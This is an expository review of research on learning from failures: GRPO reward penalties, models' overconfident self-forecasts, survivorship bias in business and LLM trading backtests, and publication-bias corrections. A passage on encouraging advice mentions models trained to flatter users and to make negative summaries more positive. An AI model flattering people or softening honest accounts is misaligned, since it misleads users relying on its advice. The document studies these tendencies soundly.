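Reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour according to rewards, can use failures as well. In GRPO, a popular version, the model attempts each problem several times and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then changes the probability of each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

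If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73, which makes it more likely in future, and each failure gets about −0.58, which makes it less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the penalties separately from the rewards. They trained one version of a mathematics model only to repeat its correct answers and another only to avoid its wrong ones. The version trained to avoid wrong answers improved whether it had one try at a problem or many, and it often did as well as a model trained with full reinforcement learning. The version trained to repeat correct answers became more accurate on the first try, but with more than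 eight tries it solved fewer problems than the model had before training.

Their explanation is that rewarding a correct answer takes probability away from every alternative, including other correct ones, while penalising a wrong answer spreads its probability among the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. Penalties therefore work only if some of those alternatives are good, so they refine what a model can already do and do not teach it something entirely new.

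Other comparisons differ on how much training on failures helps. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found almost no difference between GRPO and a method that trains on successes alone, while Chaudhry found a large one.

| Experiment | Before training | Successes only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
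| Xiong and colleagues: LLaMA-3.2-3B, mathematics | 13.1% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Chaudhry: Qwen3-4B, number problems, one round of attempts | 67.3% | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Chaudhry: the same, three rounds of attempts | 67.3% | 70.1% | 77.8% |

The disagreement comes partly from how fresh the successes were. Xiong and colleagues kept collecting new attempts as the model improved, whereas Chaudhry's main comparison used a single batch from the untrained model. Three rounds of new attempts closed about 30% of the gap. GRPO collected new attempts at each of its 300 steps, so fresher data may explain some of the rest. Poor tuning probably does not explain it, because Chaudhry searched for good settings for the successes-only method but used a borrowed recipe for GRPO. The experiment covered only one artificial task and one small model, so the result may not carry over to others.

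Xiong and colleagues also found that in a simpler form of reinforcement learning than GRPO, training on problems where every attempt failed could make the model significantly worse, and that most of GRPO's advantage over the simpler form came from ignoring these problems. But the model then learns nothing from the hardest problems. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), none of four training methods enabled the model to solve a task that it could not already solve occasionally. With all the methods tested, the model learned an easier version, which it solved about 20% of the time before training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar outcome for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and training gave it no new ability to fix bugs.

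Even successful training may not enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. GRPO made Chaudhry's model much more reliable on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the model solved 98% of them before GRPO training, and the trained versions solved about 96%.

### Putting failures back

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues that language models inherit the scientific literature's bias toward positive results, and that publishing more failures would correct this. The paper reports no experiments but cites two studies in which models learned from failures. The results of those studies are more mixed than the argument suggests.

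Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, started with a model trained on US patents to predict the products of chemical reactions. They gave it 22 successful reactions of a particular kind and used 748 failed ones to train a separate program to tell success from failure. That program's ratings served as rewards for reinforcement learning, after which the model correctly predicted 58.6% of successful test reactions. Fine-tuning on the 22 successes alone gave 54.9%, no better than the original model.

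With 220 successes, the result reversed. Fine-tuning on successes alone reached 68.5%, while reinforcement learning with the failures reached 63.2%. The extra 198 successes added almost 14 percentage points, while the 748 failures added less than four. Failures seem most useful when successes are scarce. But in the team's second dataset, from real laboratory screening, reinforcement learning had a small lead both when successes were scarce (44.1% against 42.7% on the test set) and when they were plentiful (89.1% against 87.7% on average).

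Some kinds of failure also teach a model more than others. Toniato and colleagues consider a reaction that yields an unexpected product more informative than an invented one that pairs ingredients with an unrelated molecule. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* likewise found that plausible wrong answers taught models much more than other wrong answers. During one phase of training, an additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on such findings by training a model to write convincing wrong solutions.

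A failed attempt can also contain a lot of good work. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) compared fine-tuning a model on 19,000 solutions that ended in a wrong answer with fine-tuning it on 19,000 that ended in a right one. Training on the wrong solutions still improved the model substantially, though its scores were 5–10% lower than with the right ones. Long solutions often include self-correction and alternative approaches, which are useful to imitate even if the final answer is wrong. Lee distinguishes experiments that failed because of a bad method from sound experiments that found no effect. Mixing the two could make a model's judgement worse, so Lee wants published failures to carry labels.

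*BaNEL* (Lee, Amos and Fanti, 2025), the other study that Lee cites, tested whether a model can improve without a single successful example. The method trains a second model to imitate the failed attempts. A program then compares how likely each new output from the original model is under the two models, and rejects it if it looks too much like a failure. The original model trains on what is left, and the cycle repeats.

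The relative gains were large. In one task, a model that had learned to draw only handwritten zeros had to reproduce exactly one of 50,000 images of sixes. Its chance of success rose 13,500-fold on average, but only from about 8 in 10²⁶ to 1 in 10²¹, so in practice it would still never succeed. In a second task, finding sums that a small arithmetic model gets wrong, the success rate rose from 0.04% to 11%. These attempts also showed that the arithmetic model struggled with numbers that start with zeros and sums with a lot of carrying. Lee, Amos and Fanti wrote a script that exploited either weakness and made the model fail at least 99% of the time.

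The method beat a rival method on four of six hard school mathematics problems, matched it on one with fewer attempts, and lost on one. Success tended to peak and then decline during training, and a developer with no successes to measure cannot tell when to stop training.

### Models' forecasts of their own success

A simpler remedy is to tell a model about its failures while it works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned a dollar for each accepted contract it completed and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and left its earlier attempts and their results in view. At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of its own success was still above 50%.

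Some of that optimism could be reasonable, because a forecaster should not disregard long experience after eight results. If that experience were equivalent to ten earlier tasks with eight successes, four more successes and four failures should lower the forecast from 80% to 67% (12 out of 18). But GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell somewhat, and it made a profit by learning to decline about half of the contracts. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the losses came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

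Barkan and colleagues did not vary the training data, so their experiment cannot show that missing failures caused the overconfidence. Training on successes might contribute, but so might human raters who prefer confident answers. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Longer tasks did not reliably improve the forecasts either. The researchers asked ten models for a new forecast after every step of a software repair, expecting the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with the problem. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

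## Success stories and the business and investment advice of language models

Computers cannot check a business plan the way they can check code, so most of what a language model learns about running a company comes from text about real companies. Business books and the business press favour the successful ones. Management researchers worked out how this misleads human readers long before people started asking chatbots for business advice.

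### Why risky strategies look better than they are

The organisational researcher Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that managers learn from a biased sample of other companies, because many of those that failed are no longer around to observe. He called this the undersampling of failure. It makes business look easier than it is and risky practices look better than safe ones, even if risk has no effect on average performance.

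Suppose 1,000 firms start with the same amount of money. Half follow a bold strategy, and 10% of these survive and multiply their money by 8. The other half follow a cautious strategy, and 80% of these survive and multiply their money by 1.2. Firms that do not survive lose everything.

| | Bold firms | Cautious firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Number that survive | 50 | 400 |
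| Average multiple among survivors | 8 | 1.2 |
| Average multiple among all firms | 0.8 | 0.96 |

Among the surviving firms, the bold strategy seems to pay more than six times as well as the cautious one. Across all 1,000 firms, both strategies lose money on average, and the bold one loses five times as much (20% against 4%). A writer who profiles the 50 most successful firms will find that all of them were bold.

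Among the survivors, cautious firms outnumber bold ones by eight to one. This is a clue, but as with Wald's planes, a reader can use it only if they know how many firms started with each strategy.

Risky strategies can look better even if they are exactly as good as safe ones. Suppose that firms' performance follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 for cautious firms and 2 for bold ones, and that any firm scoring below −1 closes. The average among the survivors is then

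σ × φ(c/σ) / (1 − Φ(c/σ))

where σ is the standard deviation, c is the score below which firms close, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. The surviving cautious firms average 0.29 and the surviving bold firms 1.02, although both groups averaged zero before the closures. Bold firms have more very good results and more very bad ones, and the closures remove only the bad ones.

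Many practices raise risk without looking like gambles. Making decisions on little information can lead to very good or very bad results, and so can spending a company's whole budget on one product. Denrell concluded that in a sample of existing companies, both practices will seem better than the safer alternatives of gathering information and spreading resources.

Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reported how Denrell came to the idea. At a seminar, a speaker described serial entrepreneurs as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that a founder would need the same traits to fail spectacularly, since one who gives up early or cannot raise money never has much to lose. He also doubted the popular advice to focus on a single core business. Many successful companies have done that, but he pointed out that Kodak and Xerox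 had done it too.

Denrell attributed at least half of the problem to missing data. Much of the rest is outcome bias, which leads people to call a decision visionary or reckless depending on whether it worked.

His argument does not show that boldness is a mistake. Some risky strategies do have better average results, but a sample of survivors can make a risky strategy look good whether or not its average results are better.

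### Why the top performers may not be the most skilled

Copying the very best performers can be a mistake even when the record includes the failures. Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that extreme success can be a sign of luck, so people somewhat below the top may be more skilled on average.

Suppose half of all fund managers are skilled, and their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are less skilled and more erratic, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Of the managers who score about 1, 76% are skilled. The share falls to 40% at a score of about 3 and to 7% at about 4. Skilled managers rarely score that high because their results vary less, so almost everyone at the top is an erratic manager who had a good year. If luck affected both groups equally, the managers with the highest scores would still be the most likely to be skilled.

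Denrell and Liu were especially interested in activities where early success makes later success more likely. A book that sells well in its first week gets a place in shop windows, which sells more copies, so a little early luck can lead to enormous sales. On his research page, Denrell describes later work in which such self-reinforcing processes produce a "dip" in the association between outcomes and quality.

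Repeated selection can also eventually lower the average skill of the survivors. In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), average skill rises at first and later falls, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking. This can happen if luck carries over from one round to the next and is occasionally enormous. Early rounds remove mostly the unskilled, but the few who last through many rounds tend to have had a huge stroke of luck.

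### Survivorship in investment records

Researchers have measured survivorship bias better in finance than in management, because old price records often include companies and funds that no longer exist. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, an often-cited 1992 paper by Stephen Brown and colleagues, showed that when failed funds drop out of a database, the remaining funds can seem to do well year after year even if no manager has any skill.

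Suppose, for example, that 200 steady funds earn nothing each year, while 200 risky funds gain or lose 20% on the toss of a coin, and that any fund that loses 20% closes. After two years, a database of the surviving funds contains the 200 steady funds and about 50 risky ones, each of which gained 20% twice. The best funds of the first year in this database are also the best funds of the second, and an investor might mistake this luck for skill.

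Earlier studies estimated that survivorship bias overstates the returns of US mutual funds by 0.1% to 0.9% a year, according to Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* The effect appears to be much larger among small Indian companies. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, studied the NIFTY Smallcap 250, an index of smaller companies on India's National Stock Exchange. From 2016 to 2025, the 252 stocks in the index at the end of the period returned 26.17% a year. By Ranse's estimate, the 1,437 stocks that had been in the index at any time during the period returned 21.23% a year. Over nine years, 100 rupees would grow to about 810 at the higher rate and about 566 at the lower one.

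Of the 1,437 missing stocks, about 16% had left the stock exchange and 33% had shrunk too much for the index, but another 33% had grown too large for it. Leaving out the companies that outgrew the index should by itself lower the return of the current members. The gap of 4.94 percentage points is therefore the net effect of some omissions that raise the return and others that lower it.

The exact size of the gap is doubtful. The exchange does not publish past membership lists, so Ranse reconstructed them by ranking stocks by the value of shares traded, as a stand-in for company size. Ranse reports that this correctly identified all 252 current members, which cannot be right because the method selects only 250 stocks. The larger portfolio also held companies in years when they were not in the index, so no investor could have chosen it in 2016.

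### Language models as traders

Researchers usually test whether a language model can invest by running a backtest, which applies the model's decisions to past prices. If they choose companies that are well known today, they start with companies that have already succeeded. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025. Only two of them (1.2%) discussed survivorship bias. About 27% discussed look-ahead bias, which arises when a test uses information that nobody had at the time.

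Not all of the other 162 papers made this mistake, since some financial tasks do not involve choosing a set of companies. But the bias can also enter less obviously, as when researchers write test questions from news stories. Kong and colleagues point out that companies that fail or quietly leave the market get less coverage. A model can then score well without having to predict which companies are about to go bankrupt.

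Li and colleagues tested how well earlier trading results hold up. The original tests were small, covering five stocks over six months for the trading system FinMem and three stocks over three months for another, TradingAgents. FinMem's developers reported a 62% gain on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, when the shares fell 20%. When Li and colleagues reran the same period, FinMem gained 20% using GPT-4o mini and 5% using the larger GPT-4o.

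They then ran FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. For each test period, they chose stocks from the companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, when the period began, including companies that later left the stock exchange. They compared the results with "buy and hold", which means buying the same stocks and keeping them. The table shows the yearly return and, in brackets, the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the returns fluctuate.

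| Stocks | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 6.7% (0.32) | −0.1% (−0.25) | 4.5% (0.09) |
| Those with strong recent returns | 9.9% (0.38) | 3.6% (0.03) | 14.0% (0.10) |

FinAgent earned more than buy and hold on the stocks with strong recent returns, but had a lower Sharpe ratio on them. Both figures are averages over many stocks and periods, so a few very large gains may have raised the average return without raising the average Sharpe ratio much. Both systems may also have had an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o's training corpus probably included later news about these companies.

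Li and colleagues took four famous stocks from the earlier tests: Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. Buying and holding them returned an average of 22% a year over the long period, more than three times the return on random stocks. Testing on stocks already known to have done well therefore inflated the returns of buy and hold. But it raised the returns of every other strategy that bought those stocks too, so survivorship bias cannot by itself explain why the language models had seemed to beat buy and hold. Short test periods and selective reporting probably explain more of that. Li and colleagues corrected for several biases at once, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

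The systems were too cautious when the market rose and took too much risk when it fell, which does not suggest that the models were simply too optimistic. An optimistic trader should do well when prices rise, but FinAgent's Sharpe ratio in strongly rising years was only 0.12, against 0.61 for buy and hold. In years when the market fell sharply, its ratio was −0.38, against −0.28 for buy and hold.

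When a language model searches for a strategy, the search adds survivorship bias of its own, because the user sees only the best candidate. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had GPT-4.1 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 propose up to 100 trading strategies each and logged every one that the system evaluated. If all the strategies are worthless and their scores differ only by chance, the best of 10 should score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Gencay therefore raised the pass mark as the number of attempts grew. Gencay also tested the strategies on later years that the search had not seen, and on stocks selected using only the information available on each date.

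None of the strategies that the models found passed, while holding a broad set of investments did. Some of the strategies may still have value, since Gencay calculates that confirming a modest advantage can take decades of data. Gencay also planted a strategy that improperly used future prices. It passed every statistical correction, so a complete log of attempts does not make up for faulty data.

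### Whether the models themselves overrate success

A backtest on surviving companies misleads the people who read its results. Separately, Kong and colleagues suggest that a model's own judgement is skewed because its training corpus contains too few failures. They argue that if a corpus is mostly about large companies that lasted, a model will learn to prefer such companies. They cite one study in which models favoured the shares of large companies when the evidence conflicted, and another in which models were more confident about larger firms.

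Those findings fit the argument but are weak evidence for it. Large companies appear in more text of every kind, including reports of their scandals and losses, so the models may favor them just because they are mentioned more often. Large companies are also often safer investments, so a preference for them could be sound.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested for survivorship bias more directly, as one of 30 biases that psychologists have found in people. It covered 20 models. In the survivorship test, the model had to pick good cases from a mixed pool, such as good suppliers from a list. One version of the prompt stated that a certain trait was about equally common among good and bad cases, at between 90% and 95% in both. The other version gave only the figure for the good cases. In both versions, the model rated from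 1 to 7 how important the trait was for telling good cases from bad.

The score was the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one. A model that rated the trait 3 when it had both figures and 5 when it had only one would score (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, about the average. GPT-4o scored 0.79 and the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 0.82, while some weaker models scored close to zero.

The test measures whether a model allows for a missing comparison group, and most of the models seemed not to. But a careful person's rating could also rise when the comparison figure is missing. The two figures together show that the trait is useless, but someone given only the figure for good suppliers can't tell whether it is useful and might reasonably choose the middle of the scale. The test gave the models no option to say they couldn't tell. It also doesn't show that a model expects too many successes,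 because the experimenters left the failures out of the question. All the models tested are now old.

Predictions about real companies come closer to business advice. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the career histories of 9,000 founders, most of them American, with names, dates and employers removed, and asked the models to predict who would succeed. Founders counted as successful if their company was sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. Only 9% of the founders met this definition.

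Chen and colleagues report each model's precision, the share of its predicted successes that came true, and its recall, the share of the real successes that it found. These figures also reveal roughly how many founders each model expected to succeed:

share predicted to succeed = recall × 9% / precision

| Model | Precision | Recall | Share predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
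| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 49% |

Six of the nine language models predicted too few successes, so missing failures did not make all of them overrate founders. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, picked about half of all the founders, more than five times the true share. The models differ so much that how developers trained them, or how each model interpreted the task, must matter a great deal.

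A yes-or-no prediction is also an imperfect measure of optimism. A model that says yes only when success is more likely than not should pick very few founders, since hardly any have a chance above 50%, but one that says yes to anyone worth a closer look could reasonably pick many more than 9%. Chen and colleagues do not print the instructions they used for the predictions, so it is hard to know which standard the models applied. Asking the models for a probability would be a better test.

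To check that models could not recognise the founders, Chen and colleagues asked models to name them. Their small-scale experiments suggested that models were about three times less likely to identify unsuccessful founders than successful ones. We would expect this if failures leave less text behind for models to train on, although successful founders may also have more distinctive careers. Some of the models tested could search the web, so the gap may partly reflect what is online now instead of what the models had learned.

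*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) used the public half of the same data to compare a language model with simpler methods. The measure was F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. The language model, given the written profiles but no examples, scored 0.13. A small statistical model scored 0.30, and a single rule that predicted success for anyone who had already sold a company or taken one public scored 0.29.

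The language model predicted poorly, but its score of 0.13 does not show whether it predicted too many successes or too few. Predicting success for every founder would have scored 0.11, and a model that wrongly rejected nearly everyone could also have scored 0.13. The data limit how well any method can do. Of the successful founders, 84% had never sold a company or taken one public, and Ihlamur found this group almost impossible to tell apart from the founders who failed.

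### Other reasons for encouraging advice

Tests of founder prediction leave out much of what happens when someone asks for advice. A person who asks a chatbot about opening a restaurant or leaving a job to write novels usually has a plan already and hopes to hear that it is good. Post-training can teach a model to flatter its users, so encouraging answers would not prove that the training corpus lacks accounts of failure. The founders in VCBench were anonymous strangers rather than users asking about their own plans, so the models' predictions could be much harsher than what the same models would tell a founder in conversation.

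Kong and colleagues describe two further causes. Training often rewards confident answers over admissions of doubt, and in research they cite, models tended to make neutral or negative text more positive when summarising it. A model that does this could turn an honest account of a failed company into a cheerful one.

Experiments could separate these explanations because they lead to different predictions. If flattery is the cause, a model should rate a plan more highly when the user says it is their own than when they say it is a stranger's. If the cause is a habit of sounding confident, the model's probabilities should be too extreme in both directions, too low for hopeless plans and too high for good ones. If the cause is missing failures, forecasts should be too optimistic whoever asks, especially in fields where failures leave the fewest traces. A model would then be more realistic about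 opening a restaurant, if official statistics count closures, than about publishing a novel, where rejections are rarely recorded.

A fair test also needs a complete list of attempts, such as every company registered in one town in one year, or everyone who entered a drama school together. Researchers could ask a model for each attempt's chance of success and compare the average with the actual success rate. VCBench isn't a complete list, because it includes only founders who had raised money from investors. Its definitions also seem to leave out companies that sold for a modest sum, counting them as neither successes nor failures.

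None of the studies above traces a model's advice to its training corpus. To do that, researchers could train two small models on the same text, add thousands of accounts of failed companies to one model's corpus, and then ask both models to forecast results for the same complete list of start-ups. If missing failures cause the optimism, the model with the extra accounts should give lower and more accurate forecasts. Lower forecasts alone would not be enough to show this, because a corpus with too many failures would also produce them.

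## Publication bias and the methods for correcting it

Researchers have measured missing failures more thoroughly in science than in business, because some funders and regulators keep lists of studies that scientists began. The usual scientific counterpart of a failed company is a null result, a finding of no detectable effect. Publication bias keeps many null results out of print. Studies that researchers did but never published are called the "file drawer."

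Most measurements of this bias sort results by statistical significance. By convention, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if someone repeated the study. If there is no real effect, an estimate is that far from zero only 5% of the time.

### How many null results go missing

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced what became of 221 survey experiments from TESS, a US programme that runs researchers' experiments on representative samples of Americans. TESS has experts review each proposal and requires enough participants to detect an effect, so careless research and tiny samples do not fully explain the null results.

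About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. If a strong result counts as a success and a null result as a failure, the recording ratio is about 3.

Most of the unpublished null results never reached an editor, because researchers did not write up 65% of the null results they found. Among the studies they did write up, journals published roughly 57% of those with null results and 63% of those with strong results, which is not a significant difference. But only about 17 studies with null results were written up, too few to rule out a preference among editors. The expectation of rejection may also discourage researchers from writing up null results. Of 26 researchers who explained by email why they had not written one up, 15 said they believed such results had no chance of publication.

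The gap looks much larger across a whole discipline. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used the language model GPT-5 mini to classify the findings in 101,475 political science articles. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and 1.7% reported only null results.

They then estimated how many null results there should have been. In political science, a test has on average about a 25% chance of detecting an effect that exists, a figure known as its power. Briggs and colleagues assumed, generously, that three quarters of the hypotheses are true. The chance that a test gives a null result is then

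1 − 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.80

If each test has a 20% chance of a significant result, a study with five independent tests would find nothing significant 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Yet studies with only null results supply under 2% of the abstracts. If every study with a significant result is published, a study without one has about a 4% chance of being published with its null results in the abstract, a recording ratio of about 26. With one test per study, the ratio would be roughly 200.

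Part of the difference from TESS comes from what the two teams counted. Franco and colleagues checked whether a study was published at all, while the other team looked at abstracts, which can also leave out null results that appear later in the article. TESS experiments are also expensive and hard to win, which gives researchers more reason to publish whatever they find.

### Missing studies and missing analyses

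A null result can disappear even when the study is published. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment has a 23% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁵). If the article reports only that outcome, the other four results are missing from the record. Researchers call it p-hacking when someone tries different outcomes, subgroups or statistical methods until something is significant.

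Publication bias seems to be common, and most of it probably happens before peer review. Briggs and colleagues cite a study of confidential journal submissions. The test results in the submitted manuscripts were already bunched in a way that suggests p-hacking, and peer review changed the pattern little. Two of the TESS researchers who had abandoned a null result later published articles supporting their original hypothesis, using smaller and less representative samples.

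Unpublished studies and selective analyses need different remedies. A full list of studies reveals which ones were never published, just as Wald's count of departing planes revealed the losses. The list doesn't reveal selective analysis, because a selectively analysed study can be both listed and published. Readers can detect selective analysis only if they know which analyses the researchers had planned before seeing the data.

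### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose a treatment has a true standardised effect of 0.2, meaning that it moves the average person by a fifth of a standard deviation. Many teams test it with 50 people in each group, which gives a standard error of about 0.2, and journals publish only significant positive results. An estimate then has to exceed 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 to appear in print, so every published estimate is at least nearly twice the true effect. The average published estimate is

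θ + σ × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)), with c = 1.96 − θ/σ

where θ is the true effect, σ is the standard error, and φ and Φ have the same meaning as in the earlier example of bold and cautious firms. Here c is 0.96 and the average comes to 0.50. Larger studies of the same treatment suffer much less:

| People per group | Standard error | Share of studies published | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
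| 50 | 0.2 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.20 |

If the treatment had no effect, 2.5% of the small studies would still be published, with an average estimated effect of 0.47. A reader who saw ten small published studies could hardly tell from their average whether the true effect was 0.2 or zero. This problem arises even though every study in the example was done without mistakes and reported honestly.

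Researchers combine studies of the same question in a meta-analysis, which averages the estimates and usually gives more weight to the precise ones. If the studies are a biased sample, the average will be biased too. Statisticians have therefore spent more than forty years looking for ways to estimate the true effect from the published results.

### Fail-safe N

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed one of the earliest checks in 1979. It asks how many unpublished studies with an average result of zero would have to exist before the combined evidence stopped being significant:

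N = (sum of z)² / 2.71 − k

Here k is the number of published studies and z is each study's estimate divided by its standard error. For ten published studies of the treatment that does nothing, the z values average 2.34 and add up to 23.4, so N is 547/2.71 − 10, or about 192. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as safe if N is above 5k + 10, which is 60 here, so the useless treatment passes easily.

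The formula's weak point is the assumption that the missing studies average zero. If journals publish only the significant positive results from studies of a useless treatment, the unpublished results average slightly less than zero. Correcting for this reduces N in this example from 192 to about 100.

Selective analysis makes fail-safe N even less reassuring. If each team measures five independent outcomes and publishes whenever one of them is significantly positive, 84 studies are enough to produce ten publications. Only 74 would go unpublished, far fewer than the 192 that supposedly make the finding safe. Fail-safe N also doesn't estimate the size of the true effect, so a reader who accepts that the effect is above zero still doesn't know whether it is 0.2 or 0.5.

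### Funnel plots, Egger's test and trim-and-fill

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its estimate on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical. Large studies cluster near the true effect at the top, and small ones scatter widely at the bottom. Without selection, the dots should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, the funnel has a gap at the bottom left.

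Egger's test turns this picture into a calculation by dividing each estimate by its standard error and fitting a straight line that relates the result to 1/standard error. Researchers take a nonzero intercept as evidence of publication bias (Andrews and Kasy 2017, *Identification of and correction for publication bias*). Suppose less precise studies report larger effects, so that published estimates follow the line a + b × standard error. Dividing by the standard error gives b + a × (1/standard error), so the intercept is b.

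The test detects that small studies report larger effects, but not why. The effects may really be larger in small trials because these trials enrol sicker patients or give each one more attention. The test is also weak when there are few studies, and it cannot work if they are all the same size.

Trim-and-fill, which Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie published in 2000, is a method that tries to correct asymmetry in the funnel plot. It uses the asymmetry to estimate how many studies are missing on the left, removes that many of the most extreme studies on the right, and recalculates the centre. It repeats these steps until the estimated number of missing studies stops changing. Then it puts the removed studies back, adds a mirror image of each on the other side of the centre, and averages all the studies, including the added ones.

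Trim-and-fill works if the missing studies are the ones with the lowest estimates and the complete funnel is symmetrical. It fails badly when publication depends on statistical significance. In the example with 50 people per group, every published estimate is above 0.39, so the average stays above 0.39 however many studies the method removes. The mirror images it adds balance around that average, so the corrected estimate cannot get close to the true effect of 0.2. Trim-and-fill can also add studies when none are missing, if small studies have larger effects for some other reason.

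### PET-PEESE

Tom Stanley and Hristos Doucouliagos developed a method that uses the slope in the funnel plot directly. If less precise studies overestimate effects more, one can fit a line through the estimates and extend it to a hypothetical study with a standard error of zero, where the overestimation would disappear. The precision-effect test (PET) relates the estimates to the standard error, and the precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE) relates them to its square. Both give more weight to precise studies.

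Suppose the published record contains equal numbers of studies of the three sizes in the table, with average effects of 0.50, 0.28 and 0.20. The simple average is 0.33, and the precision-weighted average is 0.23. PET gives an estimate of 0.11, and PEESE gives 0.18. PEESE does better because the exaggeration shrinks quickly as studies get larger, and its curve fits that pattern better than PET's straight line.

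PET is the better method if the true effect is zero. The average published estimate is then 2.34 times the standard error, so the averages lie exactly on a straight line that reaches zero when the standard error is zero. Researchers therefore usually run PET first and switch to PEESE if the PET estimate is significantly above zero.

Under that rule, a small change in the data can move PET's result from just significant to just not significant and, in an example like this one, change the reported effect from 0.18 to 0.11. The method also needs studies of very different sizes. Like Egger's test, it treats any real tendency for small studies to have larger effects as bias.

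### P-curve

P-curve, which Uri Simonsohn and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses only the p-values of significant results. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as far from zero if there is no real effect. When there is no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so 20% fall below 0.01 and 20% between 0.04 and 0.05. When there is a real effect, small p-values are more common. In the example with 50 people per group, 34% fall below 0.01 and only 13% between 0.04 and 0.05. P-curve finds the effect size that best fits the observed p-values.

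A method that uses only significant results, such as p-curve, is unaffected by how many null results are missing. But it assumes that significant results are equally likely to be published whether p is 0.001 or 0.049, and p-hacking violates this assumption. A researcher who stops testing as soon as a result becomes significant tends to get a p-value just under 0.05, and the extra p-values there can make a real effect look smaller than it is.

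P-curve also estimates something narrower than most readers want, the average true effect among studies with significant results rather than among all studies. Suppose half of all studies test something with an effect of 0.4 and half test something with no effect, all with a standard error of 0.2. The average effect across all studies is 0.2, but about 95% of the significant positive results come from studies of the real effect, so p-curve gives an estimate close to 0.4.

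### Selection models

The most direct approach is to estimate the filter itself. The statistician Larry Hedges published an early selection model in 1984. Such a model has one part for the true effects and another for the chance that a result reaches print, and a computer finds the values that together fit the published studies best. Andrews and Kasy, whose article appeared in its final form in 2019, write the effect of the filter like this:

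published density of x = p(x) × f(x | θ) / E[p(X) | θ]

Here f(x | θ) is the probability density of an estimate x before selection, when the true effect is θ, and p(x) is the chance that a study with that estimate gets published. The denominator is the average chance of publication for studies of that effect, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by p(x) reverses the filter. Suppose significant results are ten times as likely to be published as null results, and a journal contains 50 significant results and 10 null ones. Counting each null result ten times gives 100 null results to 50 significant ones, so a third of all the studies found significant results, compared with five sixths of the published ones.

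The same formula can correct a single study. Suppose a published estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, and that tenfold filter applies. Andrews and Kasy's corrected estimate is about 0.37, the true effect at which half of all published estimates would fall below 0.5.

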